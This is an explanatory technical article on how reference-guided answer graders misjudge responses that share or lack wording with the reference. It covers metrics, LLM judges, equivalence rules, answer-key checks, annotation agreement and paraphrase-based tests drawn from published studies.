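# Surface overlap errors in reference-guided answer graders

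## How graders compare a response with a reference, and how shared wording misleads them

A reference-guided grader is a program or model that judges whether an answer to a question is correct by comparing it with a *reference answer*, which people already accept as correct. The answer being judged is called the *response* and usually comes from a language model. The grader receives the question, the reference and the response, and returns "correct" or "incorrect", or in some designs a number between 0 and 1. Researchers use such graders to score language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and developers use them in training, where the verdict serves as a reward. *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for testing such graders, defines the grader as a function R(q, gt, r) of the question, the reference ("ground truth") and the response, and its accuracy as the share of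 cases in which its output matches a known label.

Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) point out in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* that comparing two answers is much simpler than answering the question. Graders still make mistakes, because a correct answer can be worded in many ways and a wrong answer can contain nearly every word of the reference. *Surface overlap* is the number of words, names or numbers that a response shares with the reference, regardless of meaning. Graders differ mainly in how much their verdicts depend on it.

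### From matching words to asking a model

Suppose the question is "What chiefly causes ocean tides?" and the reference is "the gravitational pull of the Moon". The responses "lunar gravity" and "It is the gravitational pull of the Moon" are both correct, while "the magnetic pull of the Moon" is wrong.

The strictest method is exact match. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a reading-comprehension benchmark, gave it the form that later work adopted, which ignores articles and punctuation and then accepts a response only if it is identical to one of the references. Exact match rejects both correct responses above. A looser variant, containment, accepts any response that contains a reference as an unbroken string. It accepts the full sentence but not "lunar gravity", and it would also accept "It is not the gravitational pull of the Moon".

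Token F1, the other metric in *SQuAD*, gives partial credit. It treats each text as a bag of tokens (here, words) and ignores their order. Let c be the number of tokens that the two bags share, m the number in the response and n the number in the reference. Precision is P = c/m, recall is R = c/n, and

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2c / (m + n),

with F1 set to 0 when the texts share nothing. If there are several references, the highest score counts. With capitals and articles removed, the tides reference becomes four tokens: *gravitational, pull, of, moon*. "Lunar gravity" has two tokens, neither of them in the reference, so c = 0 and F1 = 0. "The magnetic pull of the Moon" becomes *magnetic, pull, of, moon*. Three of its four tokens match, so P and R are both 3/4 and F1 = (2 × 3) / (4 + 4) = 0.75.

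The wrong answer scores 0.75 and the right one scores 0. No threshold can fix this, because one low enough to accept "lunar gravity" would accept every response. Ignoring "of" as an uninformative word only lowers the wrong answer's score to 0.67. Bulian and colleagues found that real answers have the same problem, with right answers scoring low and wrong ones scoring high. For a question about whose army liberated Warsaw in 1806, "Napoleon" scores 0 against the reference "Napoleon's". For a question about complexity theory, "P is not equal to NP" scores above 0.8 against the reference "NP is not equal to co-NP", although it is a different claim and the wrong answer.

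Embedding similarity is meant to compare meaning instead of spelling. A language model turns the words of each text into vectors, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when words occur in similar contexts. The grader then measures how close the two sets of vectors are. This helps with synonyms. In *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models*, Risch, Möller and colleagues (2021) found that on pairs of answers with no word in common, such similarity scores tracked human judgement better than word-matching metrics did. But someone has to choose how similar two answers must be to count as a match. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) applied BERTScore, a well-known similarity measure, with a threshold of 0.5. On answers to Natural Questions, a benchmark of real search queries, it agreed with human verdicts in 68% to 76% of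 cases, and plain word matching agreed more often on every set of answers. "Magnetic pull" and "gravitational pull" are also close in meaning, so there is little reason to expect similarity alone to separate them.

A *rule-based verifier* checks only the final answer in a response. In the procedure described in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025), code splits the response into a reasoning trace and a final answer y, then returns 1 if y is equivalent to the reference y\* and 0 otherwise. The hard part is deciding whether two answers are equivalent. Fixed rules can treat 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number. But in an example from *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026), whether 1 + 3.14 is the same answer as 1 + π depends on the question and on how strictly the examiner wants it marked. For the tides question, a programmer would have to foresee "lunar gravity" and write it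 into the rules.

*Model-based verifiers* use a language model to compare the response with the reference. The simpler kind is the prompted LLM judge. Wang and colleagues gave theirs the question, the list of references and the response, and asked for a yes or a no. Such a judge can use facts that appear in neither the response nor the references. For example, when asked for a former name of Beijing, a model may answer "Jicheng" where the reference has "Peking", and comparing the strings won't show that both are correct. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, use this case to argue for judges with knowledge of their own. But the prompt doesn't guarantee that the verdict depends on meaning rather than shared words, or on the reference rather than the model's prior knowledge.

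The other kind of grader is a model trained specifically for the task. Bulian and colleagues built an early one, BEM, by training the language model BERT on human judgements of whether one answer could replace another. Their raters accepted a response if it kept all the important information in the reference and added nothing misleading. Later verifiers are larger and are often trained on labels from other models. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 160,000 verdicts from a 72-billion-parameter model. This saves human labour, but the smaller model may also learn any mistakes the larger one makes about wording.

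### Why training relies on these graders

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model (the *policy*) writes responses, a grader scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The method first succeeded in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare two numbers or run the code against tests. Much of what people want models to learn can't be checked this way. Su and colleagues examined real exam questions and found that only 60.3% of the mathematical ones had a single numerical answer that rules could check. The share was 45.4% among questions from many subjects, including medicine, law and economics. Long reference answers are part of the problem. References in their mathematics test set averaged between 34 and 54 words, depending on school level, compared with one word in GSM8K, a standard set of arithmetic problems.

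A model could instead grade such answers without a reference, but Su and colleagues consider that much harder, about as hard as finding the first mistake in a piece of reasoning. Different models largely agree when they have an expert's reference. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was above 0.86 between Su and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter judge and OpenAI's GPT-4o. This agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because two judges that rely on shared words in the same way would also agree.

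Su and colleagues also tried word overlap itself as the reward. They measured it with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. In one comparison on mathematics, the model trained with this reward scored 41.7%, below the untrained model's 43.4%. Training with a simple containment rule as the reward instead raised the score to 57.2%.

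### Two errors and four kinds of case

A grader's *false-negative rate* is the share of correct responses it rejects, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong responses it accepts. Because the two rates have different denominators, overall accuracy can be high even when one of them is also high. For example, a grader that accepts everything has a false-negative rate of zero and a false-positive rate of 100%, but its accuracy is high whenever most responses are correct.

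An answer can be correct or incorrect, and its surface overlap with the reference can be high or low, which makes four combinations. The table gives an example of each for the tides question, along with the verdict of a grader that only counts shared words and accepts answers with a token F1 of 0.5 or more.

| | High overlap with the reference | Low overlap with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct response** | "mainly the gravitational pull of the Moon" (F1 0.89): accepts, rightly | "lunar gravity" (F1 0): rejects, a false negative |
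| **Wrong response** | "the magnetic pull of the Moon" (F1 0.75): accepts, a false positive | "wind blowing over the ocean" (F1 0): rejects, rightly |

Ho, Boudin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, used a cut-off of 0.5 to convert F1 scores into verdicts when they compared metrics with human judgement. This cut-off would reject a correct answer in one of their examples, where "Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)" scores 0.4 against the reference "EPA".

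A grader that only counts shared words gives the right verdict when correct answers overlap heavily with the reference and wrong answers don't. It fails on correct answers with low overlap and wrong answers with high overlap, but these are far less common in ordinary test data. On the ten sets of answers that Wang and colleagues collected, word matching agreed with human verdicts between 80% and 92% of the time. A grader can therefore reach fairly high accuracy on ordinary responses while doing little more than matching strings, and a test has to include both kinds of hard case deliberately to detect this.

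### How researchers found the problem

The difficulty predates language models that write full sentences. Bulian and colleagues trace it to Voorhees and Tice (2000), who proposed string patterns for checking answers and warned that a program can hardly determine which differences between two strings matter. For two decades, most researchers still used exact match and F1, assuming that these metrics were harsh but penalized all systems equally.

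In *Answering Open-Domain Multi-Answer Questions via a Recall-then-Verify Framework*, Shao and Huang (2021) checked 25 of the 1,323 answers from their question-answering system that a benchmark had marked wrong, and judged 20 of them correct. Thirteen of these meant the same as a reference answer and differed only on the surface, while the other seven were valid answers that the benchmark's annotators had not listed. Because the sample was small, the true share of correct answers among those marked wrong could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%, and Shao and Huang were judging their own system. The seven unlisted answers were rejected because the reference list was incomplete, so even a grader that recognized every rewording would have had nothing to match them with.

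Kamalloo and colleagues did the same at a larger scale two years later. They took 301 questions from Natural Questions, collected 1,490 distinct answers from 12 systems, and had two people judge each answer without knowing which system wrote it. OpenAI's InstructGPT, with no worked examples in its prompt, got 12.6% right by exact match and 71.4% by human judgement. Much of that gap arises because a model that replies in sentences can hardly ever match a two-word reference exactly. But the ten systems that looked up passages before answering also gained between 13 and 22 points under human judgement, and the order of the systems changed, so exact match had not penalized all systems equally.

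Kamalloo and colleagues examined why exact match had rejected 493 answers that human judges accepted. Half of these false negatives (50.3%), the largest group, meant the same as the reference but were worded differently, such as "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" for "B. R. Ambedkar". Another 20.6% came from questions that ask for lists or have many valid answers, and 15.0% were answers more or less specific than the reference, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960".

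Wang and colleagues then used such human verdicts to build EVOUNA, a benchmark for graders. It covers five answering systems on about 3,000 questions from Natural Questions and 1,900 from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. Word matching gave every system a lower score than the human verdicts did, by 10 to 17 points on Natural Questions and 7 to 8 on TriviaQA.

Findings like these led researchers to adopt model-based verifiers, which produced far fewer false negatives. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, an InstructGPT judge reduced the 493 missed answers to 149, and GPT-4 reduced them to 137. Ho and colleagues compared grading methods on 1,288 answers to reading-comprehension questions and found that the correlation with human judgement was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1, and 0.85 for the best of three LLM judges.

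The same judges accepted wrong answers that exact match would have rejected. Among the answers that InstructGPT gave without examples and people rejected, 47 contained unsupported claims, typically inside a long and confident statement. The InstructGPT judge accepted 30 of these and GPT-4 accepted 9. On EVOUNA, a GPT-3.5 judge agreed with people on only 69.5% of Bing Chat's long answers to Natural Questions, compared with 82.3% for word matching. It wrongly accepted a response naming Dr. Bidhan Chandra Roy as the first chief minister of West Bengal when the reference was "Prafulla Chandra Ghosh". Both names contain "Chandra", but that does not show that the shared word caused the error. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge relied on its own knowledge and overlooked the reference.

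A judge can find it harder to reject a response that partly overlaps with the reference than one that gives a plainly different name. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), a study of nine LLM judges on TriviaQA, GPT-4 Turbo caught 98.3% of the responses that named the wrong entity but only 33.9% of those that were too vague to count as correct. Such vague responses often repeat part of the reference but omit the detail needed to make them correct.

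Newer models still withhold credit from some correct responses. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) ran several graders on fresh EVOUNA answers and measured how much credit each one withheld from correct responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. Exact match withheld 0.82 on average, containment 0.28, and a yes-or-no judge built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 0.20. BEM withheld less, 0.15, but gave wrong responses an average credit of 0.40. People also checked each response against the facts, and some of the responses that the LLM judge rejected were true answers that no reference contained, so wording does not explain all of the credit it withheld.

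## Deciding which answers count as correct before writing any test

Nobody can calculate a grader's false-positive or false-negative rate until someone decides which responses are correct. Suppose a test contains 100 responses, of which 60 are plainly right, 25 are plainly wrong, and 15 give only a year where the reference gives a full date. A grader accepts the 60 and the 15 and rejects the other 25. If a bare year counts as correct, the grader has made no mistakes. If it doesn't, the grader has accepted 15 of the 40 wrong responses, for a false-positive rate of 37.5%.

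The *equivalence rule* is the written statement of which differences from the reference leave an answer correct. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a high error rate comes from a bad grader or from a grader that follows a different rule from the people who labelled the test. The rule also has to be written before the grader runs, because anyone who settles doubtful cases afterwards can settle them in the grader's favour.

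### What the rule has to settle

Whether a response can be more or less specific than the reference depends on the question. Bulian and colleagues' raters did not accept "June" for "every June". But "secondary school" is a good answer where the reference is "secondary school teachers", because the question was which teachers retire the most. A rule requiring the reference's level of detail would reject it, so the rule should require as much detail as the question needs.

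Responses can also include information that the reference answer doesn't. Asked which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency, one system answered "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication", and Bulian and colleagues' raters accepted it although the reference had only "HIV/AIDS". False additions are harder to judge. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, print a response about the North African country where Yves Saint Laurent was born. It correctly names Algeria but adds that his family moved to France when he was six months old. In fact, he lived in Oran until his late teens. A grading rule might ignore this kind of error in quiz answers but probably shouldn't in medical advice.

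Some responses offer several candidates, such as "the Moon's gravity or the wind" for the question about tides. Others name the wind first and then give a correction. The rule should cover each case separately. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) includes the grading prompt for IMO-AnswerBench, a set of mathematics problems, and that prompt tells the grader to reject any solution without a clear, unambiguous final answer.

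A response may also be only partly complete, such as one that gives only the first of an equation's two roots, 27/7 and −8/7. The prompt for *CoSineVerifier* (2025), a verifier for scientific questions, requires every part to match. The prompt in *ATLAS* (2025), a benchmark of difficult science questions, tells the judge to decide from the question whether partial correctness is acceptable, so two judges could apply different rules to the same response. CoSineVerifier accepts the two roots in either order unless the question specifies one, as a request to list the planets from the Sun outwards would.

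Whether an alias such as "lunar gravity" counts as correct depends on the question, because some questions require one particular name. For example, "gold" and "Au" name the same element, but only "Au" answers a question about its chemical symbol.

A rule for numeric answers has to state a tolerance, and published prompts set very different ones. IMO-AnswerBench requires exactly the same value. CoSineVerifier accepts values that agree after rounding to two decimal places, and *Milestones over Outcome* (2026), a study of geometry problems, accepts a difference of up to 0.02. The official prompt for FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of science problems, allows rounding, so 6.69 matches 6.7 (reprinted in Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, 2026). ATLAS allows a relative error of up to 0.1 (10%). *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to solve mathematics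 problems with tools, treats two numbers as equal if they have the same sign and differ by no more than 1.0. The table applies each rule literally to two responses when the reference is 6.7.

| Grading prompt | What it allows | Response 6.69 | Response 6.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-AnswerBench, in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* | the exact value only | reject | reject |
| *CoSineVerifier* | equality after rounding to two decimals | reject | reject |
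| *Milestones over Outcome* | a difference of up to 0.02 | accept | reject |
| FrontierScience-Olympiad, in Iwase and colleagues | rounding, as in 6.69 for 6.7 | accept | reject |
| *ATLAS* | a relative error of up to 0.1 | accept | accept |
| *AgentMath* | a difference of up to 1.0 | accept | accept |

The two most lenient rules agree here only because of the size of 6.7. If the reference were 0.3, AgentMath's rule would accept 0.9, which is three times the reference, but ATLAS's would not. If it were 1,000, only ATLAS's rule, of the two, would accept 1,050. The tolerance therefore has to suit the numbers in the test, and sometimes the individual question, as with Zhao and colleagues' pair 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π.

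The criteria also need a rule for units. CoSineVerifier accepts "16" for "16 km", which is risky unless the question asks for kilometres. Question writers can prevent most such disputes. *FrontierScience* (2026) instructs them to name the unit and its symbol, define the variable they ask for, and make sure the answer is a single number or expression.

### One response, opposite verdicts

Ibrahim and colleagues trained five language models to sound warmer and measured how many more factual errors they made. Warm models add conversational text around their answers, so the researchers wrote a lenient prompt for their judge, GPT-4o. The judge receives a correct and an incorrect answer from the dataset. It should accept a response if any part of it agrees with the correct answer, and reject it only if it agrees with the incorrect answer or contradicts the correct one.

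*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) studies systems that look up documents before answering, and compares questions asked all at once with questions that a user reveals over several turns. Its judge accepts equivalent names, spellings, dates and number formats, and allows extra details that don't change or contradict the answer. The judge must reject a response that gives several possible answers for the same target without choosing one.

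If the dataset's incorrect answer is "the rotation of the Earth", the response "It is either the Moon's gravity or the wind" is correct under Ibrahim and colleagues' prompt, because one part agrees with the reference and nothing in it matches the listed error. Under Handa and Azad's prompt it is incorrect. A judge that followed the first prompt perfectly would therefore produce a false positive on a test labelled under the second. The first prompt is also ambiguous when a response contains both the reference answer and the listed error. For "either the Moon's gravity or the rotation of the Earth", one line of the prompt calls for acceptance and another permits rejection.

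Comparisons between systems can be less sensitive to the rule. Handa and Azad used token F1 as their main score and the judge only as a check on three of their ten models. Spreading a question over several turns lowered scores by 4.1 points on F1 and 3.8 on the judge. The same rule applied to both conditions, so much of its effect cancelled out. That doesn't happen with a grader's error rates, because the rule determines which responses go into each denominator.

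### A definition that works in one direction

The most careful published definition comes from Bulian and colleagues. Let q be a question, c a passage that contains the answers, a₁ the reference and a₂ the response. Then a₂ is a good answer in place of a₁ if two conditions hold, taking q and c into account:

1. a₂ contains at least the relevant information in a₁, and omits none of it.
2. a₂ adds no misleading information and no excessive superfluous information.

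This relation is asymmetric. "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" can replace "HIV/AIDS", but if the longer answer were the reference, the shorter one would omit something relevant and fail the first condition. Token F1 is the same in both directions, because swapping the two texts only swaps precision and recall. Exchanging the reference and the response in a labelled pair therefore makes a new test case, which needs a new label.

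The passage matters less often than the question, but some judgments depend on it. For example, the reference answer to one question about Nikola Tesla's predictions is "women", and "Queen Bees" is acceptable only because the passage uses it as a metaphor for women. A grader that doesn't see the passage can't fairly be expected to know this, so annotators should normally see the same material as the grader.

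Bulian and colleagues collected their labels on SQuAD. To get realistic answers for its training questions, they split the questions into five parts and trained five models, each on four of the parts, and had each model answer the part it had not seen. Three other systems answered the development questions. The researchers discarded answers identical to a reference and showed raters the rest, along with the question, the passage and the reference. Raters answered up to four yes-or-no questions:

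1. Is the second answer completely different from the first?
2. Would it convey at least the same information, without leaving out anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous?
3. Does it remove important information?
4. Does it add misleading or excessive superfluous information?

A "yes" to the first or second question ended the rating. The response counted as equivalent only if the rater answered "no" to the first and "yes" to the second. The last two questions recorded why a response had failed. An earlier version asked whether the second answer could be used in place of the first and gave the details in separate instructions. Raters often got confused, and putting the exact criteria into the question worked better. The researchers also avoided the word "equivalence" because people interpret it in different ways.

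Raters gave 23,260 ratings to 17,655 examples and judged 55% of the pairs equivalent. They agreed fully on over 88% of the examples with more than one rating, and Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure on which 1 is perfect, was 0.84. But only about one example in seven had a second rating, and these examples came from a single system's answers, so the agreement figures are weaker evidence about the rest of the labels. The researchers settled most disagreements by majority vote and chose a label at random for the ties, of which there were fewer than 25.

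### Checking the reference answers first

No equivalence rule can repair a reference that is wrong or incomplete. Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) met this problem while building a test of what language models know about Kiswahili and English, described in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*. On some short-answer questions, many models kept giving the same valid synonym, which was missing from the list of accepted answers. The judge prompt allowed differences only in capitals, hyphens and spacing, and the prompt that generated the questions told the model to list spelling variants but no synonyms. Together, these instructions guaranteed false negatives for any question with a valid synonym.

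Lelièvre and colleagues used three judge models from different companies and took the majority verdict. A majority vote can't reveal that the answer list lacks a valid synonym, because all three judges are instructed to reject answers that aren't on it. Such gaps were easier to find because each judge had to write a justification that people could read, and because different models gave the same rejected answers. A native speaker later reviewed 138 Kiswahili questions, dropped three and edited ten, mainly to add valid answers missing from the list.

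This suggests a check that takes little expert time. An evaluator can run several strong models on the questions, collect the answers that don't match the key, and have an expert look first at those that several models share. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) did something similar with four physics benchmarks, limiting expert review to questions on which the original evaluation had rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One rejected answer, for the tension in a rope, was identical to the reference once its numerator and denominator were multiplied by √6. The key was right and the grader was wrong, so the expert has to examine both. The method misses errors in the key that the models share, because their answers match it, so the expert should also read a random sample of matching answers.

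Some questions have no single correct answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes one that asks for the geometric mean of 8 and −10. The answer key gives 4i√5, which relies on complex numbers, so "undefined" is marked wrong, although it is the usual answer for real numbers. The test writer can state the convention in the question, accept both answers or drop the question. When Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021) added valid answers to the reference lists of three benchmarks in *What's in a Name?*, exact-match scores rose on all three.

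### Labelling the cases

Once the rule is written and the key checked, two annotators should label every case independently. They should see the question, the reference, the response and the rule, but not the grader's verdict or the test writer's intended label. The published results should include the annotators' level of agreement before any discussion.

Raw agreement alone is misleading when most responses are correct. If two annotators each mark 90% of responses correct, they will agree on 82% of cases by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

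κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. If these annotators agree on 90% of cases, κ is only (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44.

Ibrahim and colleagues report the right agreement figures but misinterpret them. Two of the researchers labelled 235 responses under the same criteria as their judge and agreed on 95.7%, with a kappa of 0.917. The judge agreed with one of them on 90.2% (0.814) and with the other on 86.0% (0.733). The researchers averaged all three kappas to get 0.821, which they describe as almost perfect agreement. But that average includes the kappa between the two people. Without it, the judge's average is 0.774, and the judge disagreed with each person at least twice as often as they disagreed with each other. High agreement also shows only that people can apply a rule consistently, not that the rule is right for every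 purpose. Someone who wanted a definite answer would object to accepting "the Moon's gravity or the wind", even if both annotators accepted it every time.

When the two annotators disagree, a third person, the adjudicator, should decide by citing the line of the rule that settles the case. If no line does, the rule has a gap, and the test writer can either add a line and relabel every case it affects or put the case in a separate group of disputed cases. *Milestones over Outcome* similarly lets its automatic evaluator return "not sure" and sets those answers aside for people to inspect.

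Keeping disputed cases separate matters most when the grader is good. Suppose it rejects 4 of 100 clearly correct responses, a false-negative rate of 4%. If the test also includes six disputed responses that were labeled correct by coin toss, and the grader rejects them all, the rate rises to 10 in 106, or 9.4%. Six of the ten errors are then cases on which people could not agree. The grader's acceptance rate on the disputed cases is still worth reporting separately, because it shows whether the grader tends to accept or reject responses that the rule doesn't cover.

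## Writing correct answers that do not look like the reference

To find out how often a grader rejects correct answers because of their wording, a test needs responses that the equivalence rule accepts but that share few words with the reference. For each case, the test writer takes these steps:

1. Pick a question whose reference answer an expert has checked.
2. Write a correct response that stays close to the reference's wording, as a control.
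3. Write a second response with the same meaning in different words.
4. Measure how much each response overlaps with the reference.
5. Give both to annotators who don't know which label the writer intended.

The control is there because a grader sometimes rejects both versions, for instance when its own knowledge contradicts the reference. In that case the rewording didn't cause the rejection.

### Kinds of rewrite

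The table lists eight ways to reword a correct answer, with the token F1 between each pair. A number or formula counts as one token. The mountain, mineral and talc examples come from *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to paraphrase the options of multiple-choice questions. That paper replaced the description of the streak test with its name, and the table reverses the pair. The interval and list examples come from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of correct mathematical answers that a rule-based verifier rejects.

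| Rewrite | Reference | Correct response | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | The mountain was covered by water | The mountain was submerged | 0.50 |
| Alias | Mark Twain | Samuel Clemens | 0 |
| Description in place of a name | streak test | drag an edge of the mineral across a tile | 0 |
| Changed sentence structure | Talc is softer than diamonds | Diamond is harder than talc | 0.60 |
| Notation or unit | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 | 0 |
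| Reordered list | −6, −8, −10 | −10, −8, −6 | 1.00 |
| Unsimplified expression | 3/4 | 6/8 | 0 |
| Answer inside an explanation | the gravitational pull of the Moon | Tides have several causes, but the main one is the gravitational pull of the Moon | 0.50 |

Half of these rewrites still score 0.5 or more. Exact match fails on a reordered list, and code that looks for a short final answer can fail on an explanation, so both belong in a test of rule-based verifiers. But a grader that only counts shared words would accept them, so they can't expose that flaw. Combining rewrites lowers the overlap. "It was submerged" changes both the verb and the subject of the first example and scores 0.25.

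Some rewrites are correct only under certain equivalence rules. Xu and colleagues sort the rewrites they found into seven classes with 31 subtypes. Their examples include 85.71 for 600/7, 1.3% for 1.27%, and "odd" for "any odd number of participants". They also treat p(x) and P(x) as the same answer, although a question could use the two letters for different functions. Pairs like these belong in the test only if its equivalence rules cover them.

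### Rewrites that preserve meaning by construction

When a program rewrites 3/4 as 6/8, arithmetic guarantees that the two are equal, so a test writer can produce thousands of cases without paying annotators to judge them. Xin (2026) used this method in *Where the Verifier Fails* to audit four rule-based verifiers. The audit started from 4,990 reference answers (2,990 from mathematics datasets and 2,000 synthetic) and used 43 transformations in 14 groups to produce 307,420 verdicts. Some transformations deliberately change the answer, but the results below cover only equivalent rewrites.

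Two of the four verifiers are configurations of math-verify, an open-source library from Hugging Face. The default configuration reads LaTeX, and the other reads only plain expressions. The third verifier, a string normalizer from the DeepSeek-Math project, tidies both answers and compares the resulting text. The fourth is a cascade that tries exact match, then numerical comparison, then symbolic algebra.

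Xin wrote down which groups of rewrites each verifier is meant to handle, and called this its contract. A rejection counts as a false negative only if the contract covers that kind of rewrite. For example, the string normalizer isn't meant to recognize unreduced fractions, so its rejection of all 2,062 of them doesn't count as a defect. Xin made these assignments using his own judgement and published them with the code so that others can dispute them.

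The audit also distinguishes a rejection from a failure to return any verdict, which happens when the code crashes, can't parse the answer or runs past a five-second limit. Without this distinction, a verifier that crashed on every wrong answer would appear to have a false-positive rate of zero. Coverage is the share of inputs that get a verdict.

| Verifier | Coverage, within its contract | Equivalent rewrites accepted, within its contract | Accepted, out of all 31,266 |
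|---|---|---|---|
| String normalizer | 100% | 95.2% | 87.0% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| math-verify, LaTeX | 100% | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| math-verify, plain expressions | 100% | 53.8% | 41.7% |

The range from 53.8% to 95.2% is not quite a comparison on identical inputs, as Xin describes it, because the contracts exclude different rewrites. The plain-expression configuration was tested on 22,953 rewrites and the LaTeX configuration on all 31,266. The last column adds the excluded rewrites back, using the rejection counts that Xin reports separately. On the same inputs, the string normalizer does no better than the cascade. The contract is useful to someone looking for bugs, but a policy in training loses its reward when the verifier rejects a correct answer, whether or not the contract covers it.

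The cascade accepted every rewrite on which it returned a verdict. It missed the rest because it failed to parse the answer, so a better parser could recover them, but a more lenient comparison would not. Equivalent rewrites can't show whether its comparison also accepts wrong answers. The two math-verify configurations always returned a verdict, but it was often wrong. They disagreed with each other on 49.9% of the pairs, so a benchmark score can depend on a setting that few papers report.

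Trivial differences in whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the within-contract failures of math-verify's LaTeX configuration and 74.1% of those of its plain-expression configuration. Both configurations rejected the LaTeX code for one half when a full stop or a line break followed it. Hugging Face had earlier reported that a verifier accepted only about 94% of reference answers when it compared each one with itself, and blamed the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. Xin's results suggest that much of the problem is easier to fix than LaTeX parsing.

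These percentages partly reflect the composition of the test, because half of the equivalent rewrites (15,704) changed only whitespace or punctuation. The LaTeX configuration rejected about the same share of these (37.2%) as of the 634 rewrites of sets (37.5%), but the whitespace and punctuation rewrites dominate the total because there are 25 times as many of them. Xin acknowledges that real responses don't contain these variants in equal proportions. Without the synthetic references, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the cascade moved slightly ahead of the string normalizer.

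Even the simplest explanatory text led verifiers to reject correct answers. When a transformation put "The answer is" before the reference, the string normalizer accepted 48.9% of the results, and the two math-verify configurations accepted 39.6% and 28.2%. Xin doesn't count these rejections as errors, because whether a verifier should extract an answer from surrounding text depends on its contract.

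This method works better for notation than for prose, where whether one word can replace another almost always depends on the question. Mercury and quicksilver are the same metal, but a program that swapped the two words everywhere would make answers about the planet Mercury wrong. Some questions also rule out a mathematical rewrite, for example 6/8 when the question asks for a fraction in its lowest terms, but such exceptions are rare enough to list.

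Lists of aliases extend the method to names. Handa and Azad give their judge the reference along with other acceptable answers, and tell it in the prompt that each counts as a full answer. A test writer who has such a list can show the grader only one entry and submit the others as responses. Fixed conversions of dates and units work similarly, but rewording whole sentences requires a person or a language model.

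### Paraphrases that a model writes and people check

Language models can reword sentences quickly, but they sometimes change the meaning, so someone has to check the results. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library that builds tests for LLM judges. In the paper's experiments, GPT-4o mini rewrote the responses and Gemini 3 Pro checked that they had the intended labels. A person could then accept, edit or reject each rewrite.

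The paraphrase test changes a response's wording and sentence structure but keeps its meaning, so the judge should give it the same score. The label-flip test keeps the response's topic and structure but rewrites it to clearly break the grading criteria, so the judge should reverse its verdict. Both tests are needed because a judge that accepts everything would pass the paraphrase test.

Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges on three sets of texts. The judges gave a yes or no on FORTRESS and HarmBench, which concern harmful requests, and scored the student essays in Persuade from 1 to 6. The table shows how often the four judges gave the expected score, on average. The first column of results comes from a separate test in which each judge scored unchanged copies of the same response.

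| Texts | Unchanged copies | Paraphrases | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS | 83.3% | 57.5% | 50.0% |
| HarmBench | 68.2% | 71.7% | 63.3% |
| Persuade | 37.5% | 60.0% | not tested |

On HarmBench and Persuade, the judges did at least as well on paraphrases as on unchanged copies, so most of their errors on the paraphrases probably have causes other than rewording. Only on FORTRESS did they do clearly worse on paraphrases, by about 26 points. Even that is weak evidence, because each test used only about ten responses, and a single response can move a judge's score by as much as 10 points. The judges also worked from grading criteria rather than reference answers, so their results may not carry over to reference-guided graders. Tests of those graders still need unchanged copies as a control, because the paraphrase column alone makes rewording seem to cause errors in all three sets,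 including errors that the judges make without it.

The reviewer of the rewrites for these three sets found nothing to edit. The rewrites may have been good, but changes in meaning are also easy to miss. Janeiro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write five paraphrases of each answer option, and two of the researchers checked a sample of 20 in English. Both accepted 19 and rejected the same one. The question was "Which two terms are used to describe weather?", and the model had paraphrased the option "wind direction and amount of erosion" as "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". The two phrases describe the same things, but the paraphrase no longer gives terms, which the question requires. A reviewer who compared the phrases without reading the question would have approved it.

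With one failure in 20, the true failure rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 25%. If it were 5%, a test with 200 unchecked paraphrases would contain about ten doubtful labels, enough to give a perfect grader a measured false-negative rate of 5%.

The instructions may have encouraged such changes. The model had to keep each option's meaning but did not have to check that the result still answered the question. It also had to write one very short version, such as the key noun alone. In one Spanish example, the option "están hechos de células" ("they are made of cells") became "células" ("cells"), which omits the relation "made of".

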